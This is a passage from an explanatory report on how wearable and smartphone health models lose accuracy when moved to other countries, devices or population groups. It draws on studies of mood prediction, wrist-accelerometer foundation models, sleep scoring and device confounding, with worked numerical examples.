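|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 41 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
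| Denmark | 24 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| India | 39 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Italy | 240 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Mexico | 20 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Mongolia | 214 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Paraguay | 28 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| United Kingdom | 72 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Average | | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The models did no better than guessing on new users, even in the country where they were trained, so the study can't show how much accuracy a mood model loses when it is used in another country. Among models tested in the country where they were trained, the highest score (Mexico) and the lowest (Denmark) came from the two smallest groups. Each test there used only four or five students, and the Mexican score had a standard deviation of 0.21 across repeated tests.

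Meegahapola and colleagues also averaged the scores by training country. Models tested on new users in other countries averaged between 0.46 and 0.55. The 0.55, for models trained in China, appears to be an error, because the seven results it is based on average 0.50. The next highest average is 0.52.

Partly personalised models scored lower abroad, averaging 0.66–0.73, compared with 0.78–0.98 at home. Some of this drop may reflect how much of the training data came from the test students themselves. A Danish student's own reports make up a larger share of a training set of about 8,000 Danish reports than of one with 151,342 Italian reports.

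### Why Europe looked easier than Asia

Among the partly personalised models, those trained in one European country did better in the rest of Europe than elsewhere. The Italian model scored 0.76 in Denmark and 0.78 in the United Kingdom, and its next best score was 0.70, in India. A model trained on all three European countries scored 0.89 within Europe, and one trained on China, India and Mongolia scored 0.79 within Asia. When the researchers used the same amount of data from each country, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.86 in Europe and 0.79 in Asia.

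Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that students in the three European countries have similar daily lives, while those in China, India and Mongolia differ more from one another. Some of their data support this. China had no strict lockdown at the time, whereas universities in the other seven countries were teaching remotely. China was also the only country where students sent most of their mood reports from outside the home. Mongolian students went to bed and got up later. The amount of data also varied, with Mongolia supplying 78% of the Asian reports and India less than 4%.

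The European advantage does not appear for new users. The published AUROC scores average about 0.48 across the six possible moves between European countries and 0.49 across the six within Asia. The finding about Europe therefore applies to foreign models that have some of the user's own data.

The mood reports also suggest concept shift. In the United Kingdom, students were alone for 87% of their negative reports and 68% of their positive ones, so being alone was associated with a worse mood. In China and Denmark, students were alone more often when their mood was positive. A model that learned the British pattern would adjust its mood predictions in the wrong direction in those two countries. But these differences may not be stable national traits, since the study followed a few dozen students in most countries for about four weeks during a pandemic.

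### Wrist movement in Britain, China and the United States

Sensori, the foundation model that Wang and colleagues built, transferred much better. Its input is 24 hours of raw wrist movement, sampled ten times a second. They pretrained it on data from 91,037 people, roughly 16,500 from the China Kadoorie Biobank and the rest from UK Biobank. They trained it to fill gaps in the data, much like SensorFM, and to match recordings from the same person, much like Apple's behaviour model.

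The developers then fitted linear probes on UK Biobank participants from most of England and applied them unchanged to four test groups:

- UK Biobank participants from Scotland, Wales and north-east England
- Chinese participants who were not in the pretraining data
- the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing (ELSA)
- the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which is American

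The table gives the AUROC for sex and the correlation r for age and body mass index (BMI).

| Test group | Country | Device and wrist | Ages of the middle half | Sex | Age | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | United Kingdom | Axivity, dominant | 56.4–68.7 | 0.996 | 0.837 | 0.733 |
| ELSA | United Kingdom | Axivity, dominant | 61.5–75.9 | 0.988 | 0.846 | 0.710 |
| China Kadoorie Biobank | China | Axivity, dominant | 57.8–71.7 | 0.969 | 0.765 | 0.511 |
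| NHANES | United States | ActiGraph, non-dominant | 51.0–67.0 | 0.976 | 0.677 | 0.596 |

Accuracy hardly changed in ELSA, a new study in the same country with the same device. The Chinese cohort also used the same device on the same wrist, so its loss of accuracy is more likely to come from differences between the populations. The American survey used a different device on the other wrist, and an idle mode on that device suppressed some of the low-movement signal, so the survey's results can't be attributed to the country alone.

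The encoder had also trained on other people from the same Chinese cohort, so the Chinese result does not test the model on a wholly unseen country. Only the probes were trained without Chinese data. The drop in performance might have been larger if pretraining had included no Chinese recordings.

Correlations can also change simply because one group has a wider range of ages. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of e and are unrelated to age, and true ages have a standard deviation of s, then

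r = s / √(s² + e²)

If a model predicts age with errors of 6 years, the correlation between predicted and actual age (r) is 0.64 in a group whose ages have a standard deviation of 5 years, 0.83 at 9 years and 0.89 at 12 years, even though the model is equally accurate in all three groups.

The spread of ages in the table corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 years in UK Biobank, 10 in the Chinese cohort and 12 in the American survey. If Sensori's errors had stayed the same size, this wider spread would have raised its correlation for age to about 0.86 in China and 0.89 in the United States. The correlation fell to 0.765 and 0.677 instead, so the raw correlations understate how much accuracy Sensori lost.

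The narrower range of BMI in the Chinese cohort explains part of its lower correlation. The middle half of the cohort spans 4.5 BMI units, compared with 5.4 in UK Biobank. By the same formula, this difference would lower the correlation from 0.73 to about 0.67, but the actual correlation was 0.51. BMI varied much more in the American survey than in UK Biobank, which should have raised the correlation.

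Wang and colleagues also predicted age with much simpler linear models, which used only the mean and standard deviation of each person's acceleration. These models did not lose accuracy outside Britain, with a correlation with age of 0.292 in UK Biobank, 0.393 in the Chinese cohort and 0.386 in the American survey. Older people moved less in all three groups, and the wider age ranges in the Chinese and American groups probably made this easier to detect. Sensori remained far more accurate in every group, but some of the finer patterns it used in Britain seem to have been less informative elsewhere.

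Sensori estimated measures of movement about as well in China as in the UK. The correlation for daily steps was 0.936 in UK Biobank and 0.938 in the Chinese cohort, and for total sleep time it was 0.866 and 0.857. The labels for these tests came from other algorithms applied to the same recordings, so the results show that Sensori can reproduce those algorithms' output in China, but not that the algorithms measure Chinese participants' steps or sleep correctly.

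Predictions of some self-reported labels also transferred. A probe that combined Sensori with age, sex and BMI identified current smokers with an AUROC of 0.833 in UK Biobank, 0.913 in ELSA and 0.844 in the American survey. Whether someone smokes is a more factual question than how they feel. The researchers did not test smoking prediction in the Chinese cohort.

Sensori's disease prediction has been tested only in UK Biobank, where adding Sensori to a model with basic clinical information improved the detection of 52 of 102 existing conditions. Wang and colleagues explain that comparable cohorts with long follow-up were unavailable and that different coding systems make diagnoses hard to match. Age and sex prediction did transfer to China, which is encouraging, but this doesn't establish that a Parkinson's disease probe fitted in England would work in China.

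### Why the two studies differ

The mood study and Sensori differ in nearly every respect that could affect transfer:

| | Mood study | Sensori's transfer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Mood at one moment | Mostly lasting traits, such as age and sex |
| Label | A point on a scale of feelings | Date of birth, sex, measured weight and height |
| Data for one prediction | Ten minutes | Up to seven or eight days |
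| Sensor | Phone use, location and nearby devices | Wrist acceleration |
| Training participants | 20 to 240 per country | 91,037 in pretraining, about 75,000 of them for the probes |

The label is probably an important part of the explanation. Age means the same thing in every country, but whether a mood counts as "negative" depends on how people use the scale. Phone features also depend more on local conditions than wrist movement does. Meegahapola and colleagues note that people switch off mobile data where it is expensive, and turn off WiFi and location to save the battery on older phones.

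Two other studies help to show how much transfer depends on the outcome being predicted and how much on the sensor data. Assi and colleagues used phone data from the same collection as the mood study, but trained models to recognise 12 activities, including sleeping, studying, shopping and sport. For new users in the country where a model was trained, AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.71. A model trained in Italy scored 0.69 in Denmark, 0.67 in the United Kingdom and 0.62 in both Mongolia and Paraguay. Models trained on phone data from a few hundred students can therefore transfer to some extent when the outcome is easier to detect than mood.

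Using body-worn sensors does not guarantee that a model will transfer to another country. For *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025) recorded heart signals and skin conductance from 111 students in India during a speech, a group discussion and an interview. The students rated their own anxiety after each activity. The researchers also used two public datasets from the Global North, one of which included a speech. When they trained models on data from one group's speeches and tested them on data from the other's, the average best AUROC was 0.62.

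Sahu and colleagues found a similar limit within India, so this result may not mean that anxiety looks different in different countries. Models trained and tested on the same activity reached 0.82. When the researchers tested them on a different activity by the same students, such as an interview instead of a speech, the best scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. These figures are probably optimistic because they are the best of many combinations of features and classifiers.

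Populations within one country can differ as much as populations in different countries. Meegahapola and colleagues cite an American study that used phone location to detect depression. Its method had an AUROC of 0.82 in students but 0.57 in a sample from across the United States. A successful test on students in another country would not have revealed that weakness.

A test abroad can look successful without showing how much performance the model lost in the move. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (2026) describes StepFM, a model pretrained only on step counts from the United States. Its mean AUROC was 0.777 in a Swiss cohort, where the best competing model scored 0.677, and 0.682 in a British cohort, where the best competitor scored 0.667. The cohorts wore different devices, so the difference between StepFM's two scores can't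 be attributed to population alone. To measure the loss, researchers would need to compare StepFM with a model trained locally on the same outcome and device.

Even a study designed for comparison can use different protocols in each country. *Comparing two wrist-worn accelerometers (Axivity AX3 and Matrix 003)* used the same devices and software with older adults in Britain and China. The British participants received the devices by post and wore them for up to eight days, while the Chinese participants received them in person and wore them for two nights and a day. Some of any apparent difference between the countries could come from the shorter recording in China.

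### Does training on more countries help?

A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose developers want to predict the average of some measure in a new country, using the average of N people spread equally over K other countries. Let τ² be the variance between countries' true averages and σ² the variance between people within a country. If the countries are like random draws from the same set, the expected squared error is

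τ² × (1 + 1/K) + σ²/N

Recruiting more people reduces only σ²/N, and adding countries reduces only τ²/K. The remaining τ² comes from how the new country differs from the rest, and data from other countries cannot remove it.

For example, suppose countries' average daily steps have a standard deviation of 1,000 and each study has enough people to make σ²/N negligible. The typical error is then about 1,410 steps with one training country, 1,120 with four and 1,030 with sixteen, so most of the benefit comes from the first few countries. The error can't fall below 1,000 without data from the new country. In practice, countries are not random draws, and a well-chosen neighbouring country may help more than several distant ones.

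To test whether training on more countries helps a model work in a new one, researchers would have to keep the total amount of data fixed. For example, they could train models on 4,000 people drawn from one, two, four or eight countries, then test each model in the same unseen country. None of the studies described here did this, so their results cannot separate the effect of more countries from the effect of more data.

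Assi and colleagues came closest by training a model on four countries and testing it in the fifth. They cut each country's data to the size of the smallest dataset. The table compares the model's AUROC for new users with those of the home model and the Italian model.

| Test country | Trained at home | Trained in Italy | Trained in four other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
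| United Kingdom | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Mongolia | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Paraguay | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The Italian model beat the four-country model everywhere, and beat the home model everywhere except Mongolia, where they tied, probably because Italy supplied far more data. In the mood study, Italian students sent about 15 times as many reports as Paraguayan students, so cutting every country's data to the size of the smallest dataset discarded most of Italy's.

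Assi and colleagues advise recruiting a reasonable number of people from several countries instead of a large sample from one. The results from their partly personalised models support this advice, since those models did best when trained in the user's own country, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.89. The scores for new users support it less clearly.

*Learning About Social Context from Smartphone Data* (2023), another study of the same phone data, found that models performed better in a new country when trained on several other countries instead of one. The models inferred whether a student was alone. For new users, models trained on data from the same country had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.76, while models trained on one other country had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.63. The best model from a single other country was 5 points below the home-country model in the United Kingdom, 7 below in Denmark and 18 below in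 Mongolia. Training on all four other countries narrowed these gaps to about 3 points in the United Kingdom and Denmark and 12.7 in Mongolia, but the four-country models also had more training data.

The researchers suggest that Mongolia was difficult partly because students there reported being alone less often. A difference in prevalence would not explain the result by itself, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Their other suggestion, that different signals indicated being with other people in Mongolia, is more plausible. The most informative features there were mainly types of app, whereas in Italy they included walking and travelling in a vehicle.

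In the mood study, training on seven countries instead of one raised the average AUROC for new users from 0.49 to 0.51. This is weak evidence that adding countries helps, because models trained on data from the users' own country also averaged 0.51. SensorFM's developers did not vary the number of countries in its pretraining data.

The choice of training country can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test of four types of model that predict childhood anaemia, though not from wearable data. Each type was trained in one country and tested in another, for all 240 such combinations of 16 countries. Most AUROCs were between 0.55 and 0.72, and some were as low as 0.40. The scores varied more between countries than between types of model.

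Transfer in that study also depended on direction. A model trained in country A could work in country B, while one trained in B failed in A. The phone data show the same pattern for inferring whether students were alone, with the Italian model scoring 0.60 in Denmark and the Danish model scoring 0.55 in Italy. This may be because a large, varied cohort can include most of the behaviour found in a small one, but not the other way round. Developers therefore can't judge how well a model will transfer from a measure of how similar two countries are, and need to test it in the country where they plan to use it.

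## How device differences break a model

Switching watches can change the data a model receives, even if the wearer's heart and gait stay the same. Some of the tests abroad, including Sensori's in the United States, changed both the device and the country, so part of the lost accuracy may come from differences in hardware, settings or software.

### From sensor to feature

Optical sensors differ in the colour of their light and in their layout. Blood absorbs green light strongly, which gives a clear pulse wave from vessels near the surface, while red and infrared light reach deeper tissue. The distance between the light source and the detector also affects how deep the light travels before it returns. Pulse rate depends only on the timing of the waves, so it can be measured reliably despite most of these differences. A model that uses the height or shape of the wave is more sensitive to them,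 and to differences in skin tone.

Accelerometers differ in range and sampling rate. One early ActiGraph, a brand common in research, took ten samples a second and registered up to about 2 g. The later GT3X+ takes 30 to 100 samples a second and registers up to 6 g. A hard running step can exceed 2 g, so the older device would record it as no stronger than a moderate one. Faster sampling can also cause errors if the software expects a slower rate. *Impact of ActiGraph Sampling Rate on Free-Living Physical Activity Measurement in Youth* warns that sampling more than 30 times a second may inflate activity counts, the summary of movement that many studies use.

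The sensor's position also affects what it records. A wrist sensor picks up typing and washing-up but records little when someone pushes a pram. A hip sensor registers that person's steps but misses most arm movement.

Some devices summarise the signal before storing it. Measurement Toolkit, an online guide to measuring physical activity, explains that limited memory and battery life forced some older instruments to do this, and that some kept only one value per minute. Researchers cannot later apply a new algorithm to the discarded signal. The sensor used in UK Biobank can store 100 readings a second for 14 days.

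Two companies can report different amounts of sleep from identical signals. Sleep laboratories score brain recordings by standard rules, but *Practice parameters for the use of actigraphy in the military operational context* reports that there is no consensus on how to score sleep from wrist movement.

Software also has to detect when a person has taken the device off, usually by looking for a long run of zeros. When researchers watched children sit still, a 30-minute cutoff kept all of the sitting time on an old ActiGraph. The GT3X+ with its normal filter was less sensitive to small movements and needed a 60-minute cutoff, because the shorter one would have counted some real sitting as missing data.

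### One walk on two watches

Sampling alone can change a step count. Suppose a counter removes gravity from the signal and adds a step whenever the reading goes above 0.30 g. A walker takes two steps a second, and each step produces a spike that rises linearly to 0.40 g over 40 milliseconds and falls back equally fast. The acceleration therefore stays above 0.30 g for only 20 milliseconds per step.

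Watch A takes a reading every 10 milliseconds and watch B every 40. The table shows each watch's highest reading for each of four steps. The last column shows what watch B would record if it smoothed the signal by storing the average of each 40-millisecond interval.

| Time of the spike | Watch A | Watch B | Watch B with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.40 g | 0.40 g | 0.30 g |
| 500 ms | 0.40 g | 0.20 g | 0.20 g |
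| 1,000 ms | 0.40 g | 0.40 g | 0.30 g |
| 1,500 ms | 0.40 g | 0.20 g | 0.20 g |
| Steps counted | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Steps are 500 milliseconds apart, or 12.5 of watch B's intervals, so every second spike peaks halfway between two readings. Over 1,000 steps, watch A counts 1,000, watch B counts 500 and watch B with averaging counts none. Real walking is less regular, but watch B would still miss about half the spikes if they fell at random times.

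Lowering the threshold to 0.15 g would fix both versions of watch B, but the counter on watch A would then count an arm gesture that reaches 0.20 g as a step. No single threshold suits both watches. A model that takes daily steps as an input would rate the owner of watch B as less active.

In *Smart Devices are Different* (2015), Stisen, Blunck and colleagues examined 36 phones and watches, covering 13 models from four manufacturers, and ran activity-recognition experiments with nine people. Differences in the sensors and in how each device handled sensor data significantly reduced accuracy, by an amount that varied with the device and the recognition method. Participants carried several devices at once, so differences between people could not explain the differences between devices, but nine people are too few to show how device effects vary between people.

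### A sleep model on three accelerometers

A more recent test included more people but has a weaker design for comparing devices. In *A robust generalizable device-agnostic deep learning model for sleep-wake determination*, Montazeri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used recordings from 453 adults who spent a night in a Toronto sleep laboratory. Each person wore one of three research accelerometers on the wrist while technicians recorded their sleep with electrodes. The researchers trained a model on 72 people who wore an Axivity, then tested it on 66 other Axivity wearers and on everyone who wore a GENEActiv or an ActiGraph GT9X.

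They measured agreement with the laboratory by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of 30-second periods on which the model and the laboratory agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. For the Axivity, these were 87% and about 55%, which gives (0.87 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.71. The table also shows results for GGIR, a widely used open method that infers sleep from long periods without a change in arm angle.

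| Test device | People | Share of the night asleep | Kappa, new model | Kappa, GGIR | Wake detected, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axivity | 66 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 | 79% |
| GENEActiv | 224 | 69% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 78% |
| ActiGraph GT9X | 91 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 77% |

Agreement fell by 0.06 to 0.08 on the two devices that were new to the model. But different people wore each device, and the Axivity test group slept better, partly because the researchers had deliberately put poor sleepers in the training set. Agreement also fell by 0.05 to 0.07 for GGIR, which was not trained on these Axivity recordings. Most of the new model's loss is therefore probably due to nights that were harder to score, although a change of device could have affected GGIR as well.

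Montazeri and colleagues also adjusted the data for differences between devices. The three accelerometers differed in their sensitivity to very small movements, so the researchers subtracted 0.029 g from one measure of movement and set negative results to zero. They scaled the arm-angle features separately for each device. Without such adjustments, the model might perform worse on a fourth device.

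Montazeri and colleagues describe the model as robust to age and sex on two of the three accelerometers. These are not the same two for each characteristic, and only the GT9X showed no significant gap in either:

| Test device | Difference in kappa, aged 65 or over | Difference in kappa, men |
|---|---|---|
| Axivity | −0.126 (p = 0.010) | −0.064 (p = 0.131) |
| GENEActiv | −0.034 (p = 0.165) | −0.064 (p = 0.008) |
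| ActiGraph GT9X | −0.047 (p = 0.289) | −0.017 (p = 0.670) |

The gap between men and women was the same size on the Axivity and the GENEActiv, but it was statistically significant only on the GENEActiv, which had more than three times as many wearers. On the GT9X, the 95% confidence interval for the age gap runs from about −0.13 to +0.04, so the true gap could be as large as the one on the Axivity. The study can't establish that any of the three devices works equally well for all ages and both sexes.

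Removing skin temperature data reduced wake detection more than changing the accelerometer did. Skin temperature rises during sleep, which helps a model distinguish sleep from lying still. When the researchers retrained the model without temperature, it detected an average of 69% of waking time, down from 78%. A watch without a temperature sensor would have to use this weaker version.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a device by putting two on the same person. *Lightweight Cross-Device Sleep Tracking on the WeBe Wearable Platform* (2026) describes a test in which a movement threshold set on a public dataset was applied to a new wristband worn alongside an ActiGraph. Both devices recorded the same person on the same night, so differences between people could not affect the comparison. But the ActiGraph, which served as the reference, was also worn on the wrist and may itself mistake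 quiet wakefulness for sleep. A stronger test would have each person wear both devices during a night in the laboratory.

### Moving an encoder to a new sensor

Foundation models might cope better with new devices because their encoders have learned from far more data. Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*. They used an encoder pretrained on 235,865 sleep-laboratory recordings of the brain, heart, muscles and breathing, but no accelerometer data. To use it with a wrist sensor, they estimated breathing and heartbeat from tiny movements recorded by the accelerometer, fed these estimates into the encoder's existing breathing and heartbeat inputs, and left the other inputs empty.

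The researchers tested the pretrained encoder on six groups of people with both wrist recordings and expert sleep-stage labels. It did better than the same network without pretraining in every group. Its AUROCs for five sleep stages ranged from 0.708 to 0.852, compared with 0.590 to 0.690 without pretraining.

The encoder also predicted later disease well in UK Biobank. With age, sex and body mass index added, its average C-index across 388 outcomes was 0.687. The C-index is similar to the AUROC but accounts for when each person falls ill. Two models pretrained on UK Biobank's own accelerometer recordings scored 0.688 together, so pretraining on the target device had no clear advantage in this test.

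These results test only the encoder, because in each setting Thapa and colleagues froze it and trained a new prediction layer on labelled recordings from that setting. A company with a new watch would need labelled overnight recordings from its own customers to do the same. The tests do not show how well a finished sleep-stage model trained on one wristband would work on another. The range of scores across the six groups does not measure the effect of hardware either, because the groups also differed in their members and their health.

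### From the wrist to the waist

StepFM was pretrained on step counts from the 2011–14 rounds of NHANES, the American health survey, in which people wore a GT3X+ on the wrist. Its developers then tested it on 7,455 people from the 2005–06 round, who had worn an ActiGraph at the waist instead. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* reports that StepFM had a mean AUROC of 0.684 over 19 health conditions, against 0.664 for the best rival, NormWear.

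That comparison shows that StepFM was the better of the two at the waist, but not how much the move reduced accuracy. The paper's results for individual conditions allow a rough estimate. The table gives StepFM's AUROC for some of the 19 conditions, followed by both models' averages over all 19.

| Condition | Wrist, 2011–14 | Waist, 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep disorder | 0.701 | 0.593 |
| Heart failure | 0.832 | 0.735 |
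| Diabetes | 0.851 | 0.759 |
| High blood pressure | 0.754 | 0.742 |
| Depression | 0.664 | 0.660 |
| Thyroid problem | 0.652 | 0.676 |
| StepFM, mean of 19 | 0.735 | 0.684 |
| NormWear, mean of 19 | 0.711 | 0.664 |

StepFM's mean fell by about 0.05, which is two and a half times its lead over NormWear. NormWear's mean fell by almost as much, although its pretraining used several kinds of physiological signal instead of wrist step counts. Both means may have fallen because the 2005–06 data contain less information about health.

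The StepFM paper presents this as a controlled test of the move from wrist to waist, but much else changed. *Epidemiology of Objectively Measured Bedtime and Chronotype in the US adolescents* (2017) reports that the earlier survey used the ActiGraph 7164, which measured movement along a single axis. The step counts also came from different software. For the wrist data, researchers ran a modern step-counting algorithm on raw three-axis signals, which the older monitor did not store.

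The surveys also differed in whether people wore the monitor at night. The bedtime study estimated when people went to bed from when they took the monitor off, whereas people in the later survey wore theirs day and night. The missing nights may explain why sleep disorders had the largest fall among the 19 conditions. The waist data also came from different people, surveyed at least five years earlier. As with SleepFM-2, the developers trained new prediction layers on the waist data, so the test did not show how a wrist model would perform at the waist without retraining.

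StepFM's tests on other makers' devices were much smaller, with 44 Fitbit wearers and 72 people with a Withings ScanWatch. The ScanWatch data contained only hourly totals, so the developers had to switch off the part of the model that processes minute-by-minute steps. In the wrist data, adding that part had raised the mean AUROC from 0.710 to 0.728. A device that exports coarser data can therefore reduce a model's accuracy even if it counts every step correctly.

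### The idle mode in an American survey

A single device setting can remove the part of a signal that a model needs. ActiGraph devices have an optional idle mode that saves battery and memory. On the GT3X+, it starts after about ten seconds without movement and cuts sampling to once a second. NHANES sampled wrist movement 80 times a second in 2011–14. At that rate, a 30-second period spent in idle mode would have 30 readings per axis instead of 2,400.

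*Characterizing ActiGraph's Idle Sleep Mode in Free-Living Assessments of Physical Behavior* (LaMunion, Brychta and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the time devices were in idle sleep mode in a nationally representative American sample of 13,649 people. The sample's size, ages and one-week protocol match those of NHANES 2011–14. Idle mode was on for 43.6% of the day on average, and for 74% of the time between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Taking the device off explains little of this, because idle mode was still on 39.5% of the time among people who wore it for at least 21 hours a day.

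The lost detail matters most for telling sleep from quiet wakefulness. To capture a repeating movement, a sensor needs at least two readings per cycle, so one reading a second can capture slow breathing but not a heartbeat of 60 beats a minute. In the Toronto study, wrist movement in the frequency range of the heartbeat was among the few features that separated motionless wakefulness from sleep on all three accelerometers. Several more common measures of movement did not separate them consistently. SleepFM-2 also relies on heartbeat and breathing estimates from the wrist, which depend on the signal that idle mode removes.

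Researchers have still published sleep estimates from the NHANES recordings. *Epidemiology of accelerometer-based sleep parameters in US school-aged children and adults* covers 11,279 people. Matthews (2025) released further nightly measures, produced with GGIR, in *NHANES 2011-2014 Sleep Data*. These estimates may be less affected, because a large change in arm angle is visible even at one reading a second. But LaMunion and colleagues, who include Matthews, write that researchers still need to establish whether methods developed without idle mode suit data recorded with it.

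Standard quality checks may miss the problem. The US health agency CDC flagged NHANES readings that human movement could not produce, such as long stretches at the sensor's limit or no gravity at all. A device in idle mode on a resting wrist still registers gravity, so its recording can look like one from a person sleeping very still.

Idle mode also leaves a pattern that a model could learn. Less active people spent more time in it, with a correlation of −0.72 between idle time and daily activity. If illness makes people less active, long flat stretches in the recording will predict illness. A model trained on these data could come to rely on those stretches, which would be missing on a device with idle mode turned off. In *Enabling the ActiGraph GT9X Link's Idle Sleep Mode and Inertial Measurement Unit*, Coyle-Asbil, Habegger and colleagues (2023) warned that this setting and one other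 directly affect what the GT9X records. Two studies using the same device can therefore collect different data if their settings differ.

### Many models from one maker

Training a model on dozens of kinds of watch from one manufacturer can still leave developers knowing little about how it will work on another's. Watches from the same company often share filters, sleep algorithms and definitions of features. The 5 million people in SensorFM's dataset wore many kinds of Fitbit and Pixel watch, but Google's software calculated the inputs for all of them, so the model's developers say it is not guaranteed to work on other companies' devices.

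Extending the formula for adding countries shows the difference. Suppose measurements of average nightly deep sleep vary between watches, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes between makers and 2 minutes between models from the same maker. Developers calibrate a model on ten watches, using enough people to make chance variation negligible, and then apply it to an eleventh.

| Ten training watches | Eleventh watch | Expected squared error | Typical error |
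|---|---|---|---|
| One maker | Same maker | 2² × (1 + 1/10) | 2.1 minutes |
| One maker | New maker | 6² × (1 + 1/1) + 2² × (1 + 1/10) | 8.7 minutes |
| Five makers, two watches each | New maker | 6² × (1 + 1/5) + 2² × (1 + 1/10) | 6.9 minutes |

A model tested on a new watch from the same maker would show an error of about 2 minutes, a quarter of the error for users of another brand. Training on watches from more makers reduces the error on a new brand, but it cannot fall below 6.3 minutes without some data from the new watch.

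Models that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, can also work well on another maker's device. El-Medany and colleagues describe a model trained on more than 3 million hospital recordings, which its developers had reduced to the single view of the heart that a portable device provides. On 24,808 recordings from the handheld KardiaMobile, it detected four kinds of extra beat or conduction fault with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. The hospital and handheld devices measure the same voltage, and experts can label the handheld recordings directly. Those scores alone do not show how much accuracy the model lost when the device changed.

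Results for smartwatch electrocardiograms vary much more. The 86% sensitivity and 94% specificity used earlier for atrial fibrillation come from a meta-analysis that pooled studies of several manufacturers' watches. More than 93% of the variation between their results reflected real differences rather than chance. Devices, patients and study designs all differed, so a buyer cannot assume that these averages apply to a particular watch.

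### When the watch is a sign of health

Device differences can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Richer people are more likely to own new watches, and they are healthier on average. If the owners of new and old watches differ in health, a model can use anything in the data that reveals which watch a person wears to predict disease. Statisticians call this confounding, because the device is associated with the outcome without affecting it.

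Suppose 1,000 people own an old watch and 15% of them have diabetes, while another 1,000 own a new watch and 5% have it. The new watch has a better filter, so its heart-rate data are less noisy. If a model trained on these data learns only to recognise the noise, it will give everyone with an old watch a 15% risk of diabetes and everyone with a new one a 5% risk.

The 200 people with diabetes and 1,800 without form 360,000 pairs with one person from each group. In 142,500 of these, the person with diabetes has the old watch and the other person has the new one, so the model ranks them correctly. It ranks 42,500 pairs the wrong way round, and the remaining 175,000 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is (142,500 + 87,500) / 360,000 = 0.64, although the model has learned nothing about anyone's body. Among owners of the same watch, its AUROC is 0.5.

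Neither splitting the data by person nor adding participants from the same cohort would expose the mistake. The clue would keep working until the link between watch and wealth changed, for instance when old watches became cheap second-hand or an employer gave new ones to all its staff.

A software update can break the link overnight. If the manufacturer sends the better filter to the old watches, their data become as clean as the rest, and the model lowers 1,000 people's estimated risk from 15% to 5%. With an alert threshold of 10%, all 1,000 would stop receiving alerts, including the 150 who have diabetes.

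The same problem can arise from the way a study hands out devices. If a clinic gives its patients a research wristband while healthy volunteers use their own watches, the model can separate the groups by hardware alone. It would then appear very accurate in the study but might fail completely once both groups wore the same watch.

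## Why errors fall unevenly across groups

A watch that suits most of its owners can still fail some of them, and an average accuracy figure can hide this. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 95% of its users and 25% for the other 5%, its average error rate is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%

The smaller group makes up 5% of the total. One in four people in it gets a wrong result, yet the average error rate is 6%, only one percentage point above the majority's. If the smaller group's error rate doubled to 50%, the average would rise only to 7.25%.

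The same arithmetic affects how developers choose between models. Cutting the majority's error rate from 5% to 4% lowers the average by 0.95 percentage points. Halving the smaller group's 25% error rate lowers it by only 0.63 points, so a developer who looks at the average will prefer the first improvement. Ordinary tests also measure the smaller group's error rate imprecisely. A random sample of 200 users would include about ten of its members, so a measured error rate of 25% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

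### Four causes and what more data can do

A model can do worse for a group for at least four reasons, and collecting more data helps with only some of them.

| Cause | Example | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Hardly anyone in the training data uses a walking frame | Yes, if the new participants come from that group |
| A sensor that measures the group worse | Less light returns from darker skin | Partly. A model can learn to correct a consistent error but can't recover a lost signal |
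| A biased label | Doctors miss more cases in one group | No, unless the new data have better labels |
| A real difference in how the condition appears | The same behaviour accompanies depression in one group and good health in another | Yes, if the model can tell the groups apart and has labelled people from each |

Having too few examples from a group is the easiest cause of uneven errors to fix. An activity model that Ustad and colleagues trained on young adults missed 23% of walking with an aid, while a version also trained on older people missed 7%.

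Adding more data with the same mix of people may not reduce errors for a smaller group. Suppose a measurement needs no correction in 95% of people and a correction of +10 in the other 5%. A model that can't distinguish the groups and minimises the average squared error will add 0.5 for everyone. Adding another million people in the same proportions would leave that correction at 0.5. A model that can distinguish them might learn the right correction from just a few dozen people in the smaller group.

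How a developer can reduce a sensor's error depends on whether the error is consistent or random. If a watch consistently reads 3 beats per minute too high in one group, the developer can subtract 3 from that group's readings. If its readings scatter twice as widely in that group, recruiting more people will not make any one wearer's reading more precise. Averaging four readings from the same wearer would halve the scatter if the errors are independent.

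### How melanin and body fat weaken the pulse signal

The light used for PPG passes through the outer skin on the way in and again on the way out, and melanin in that layer absorbs some of it each time. Suppose the layer lets through 90% of the light in each direction in one person and 60% in another. Compared with skin without melanin, the sensor then receives 81% as much light from the first person and 36% as much from the second. The pulse wave and the steady baseline shrink by the same factor, but the sensor's electrical noise does not, so the wave is harder to pick out. The watch can shine a brighter light, but this drains the battery faster.

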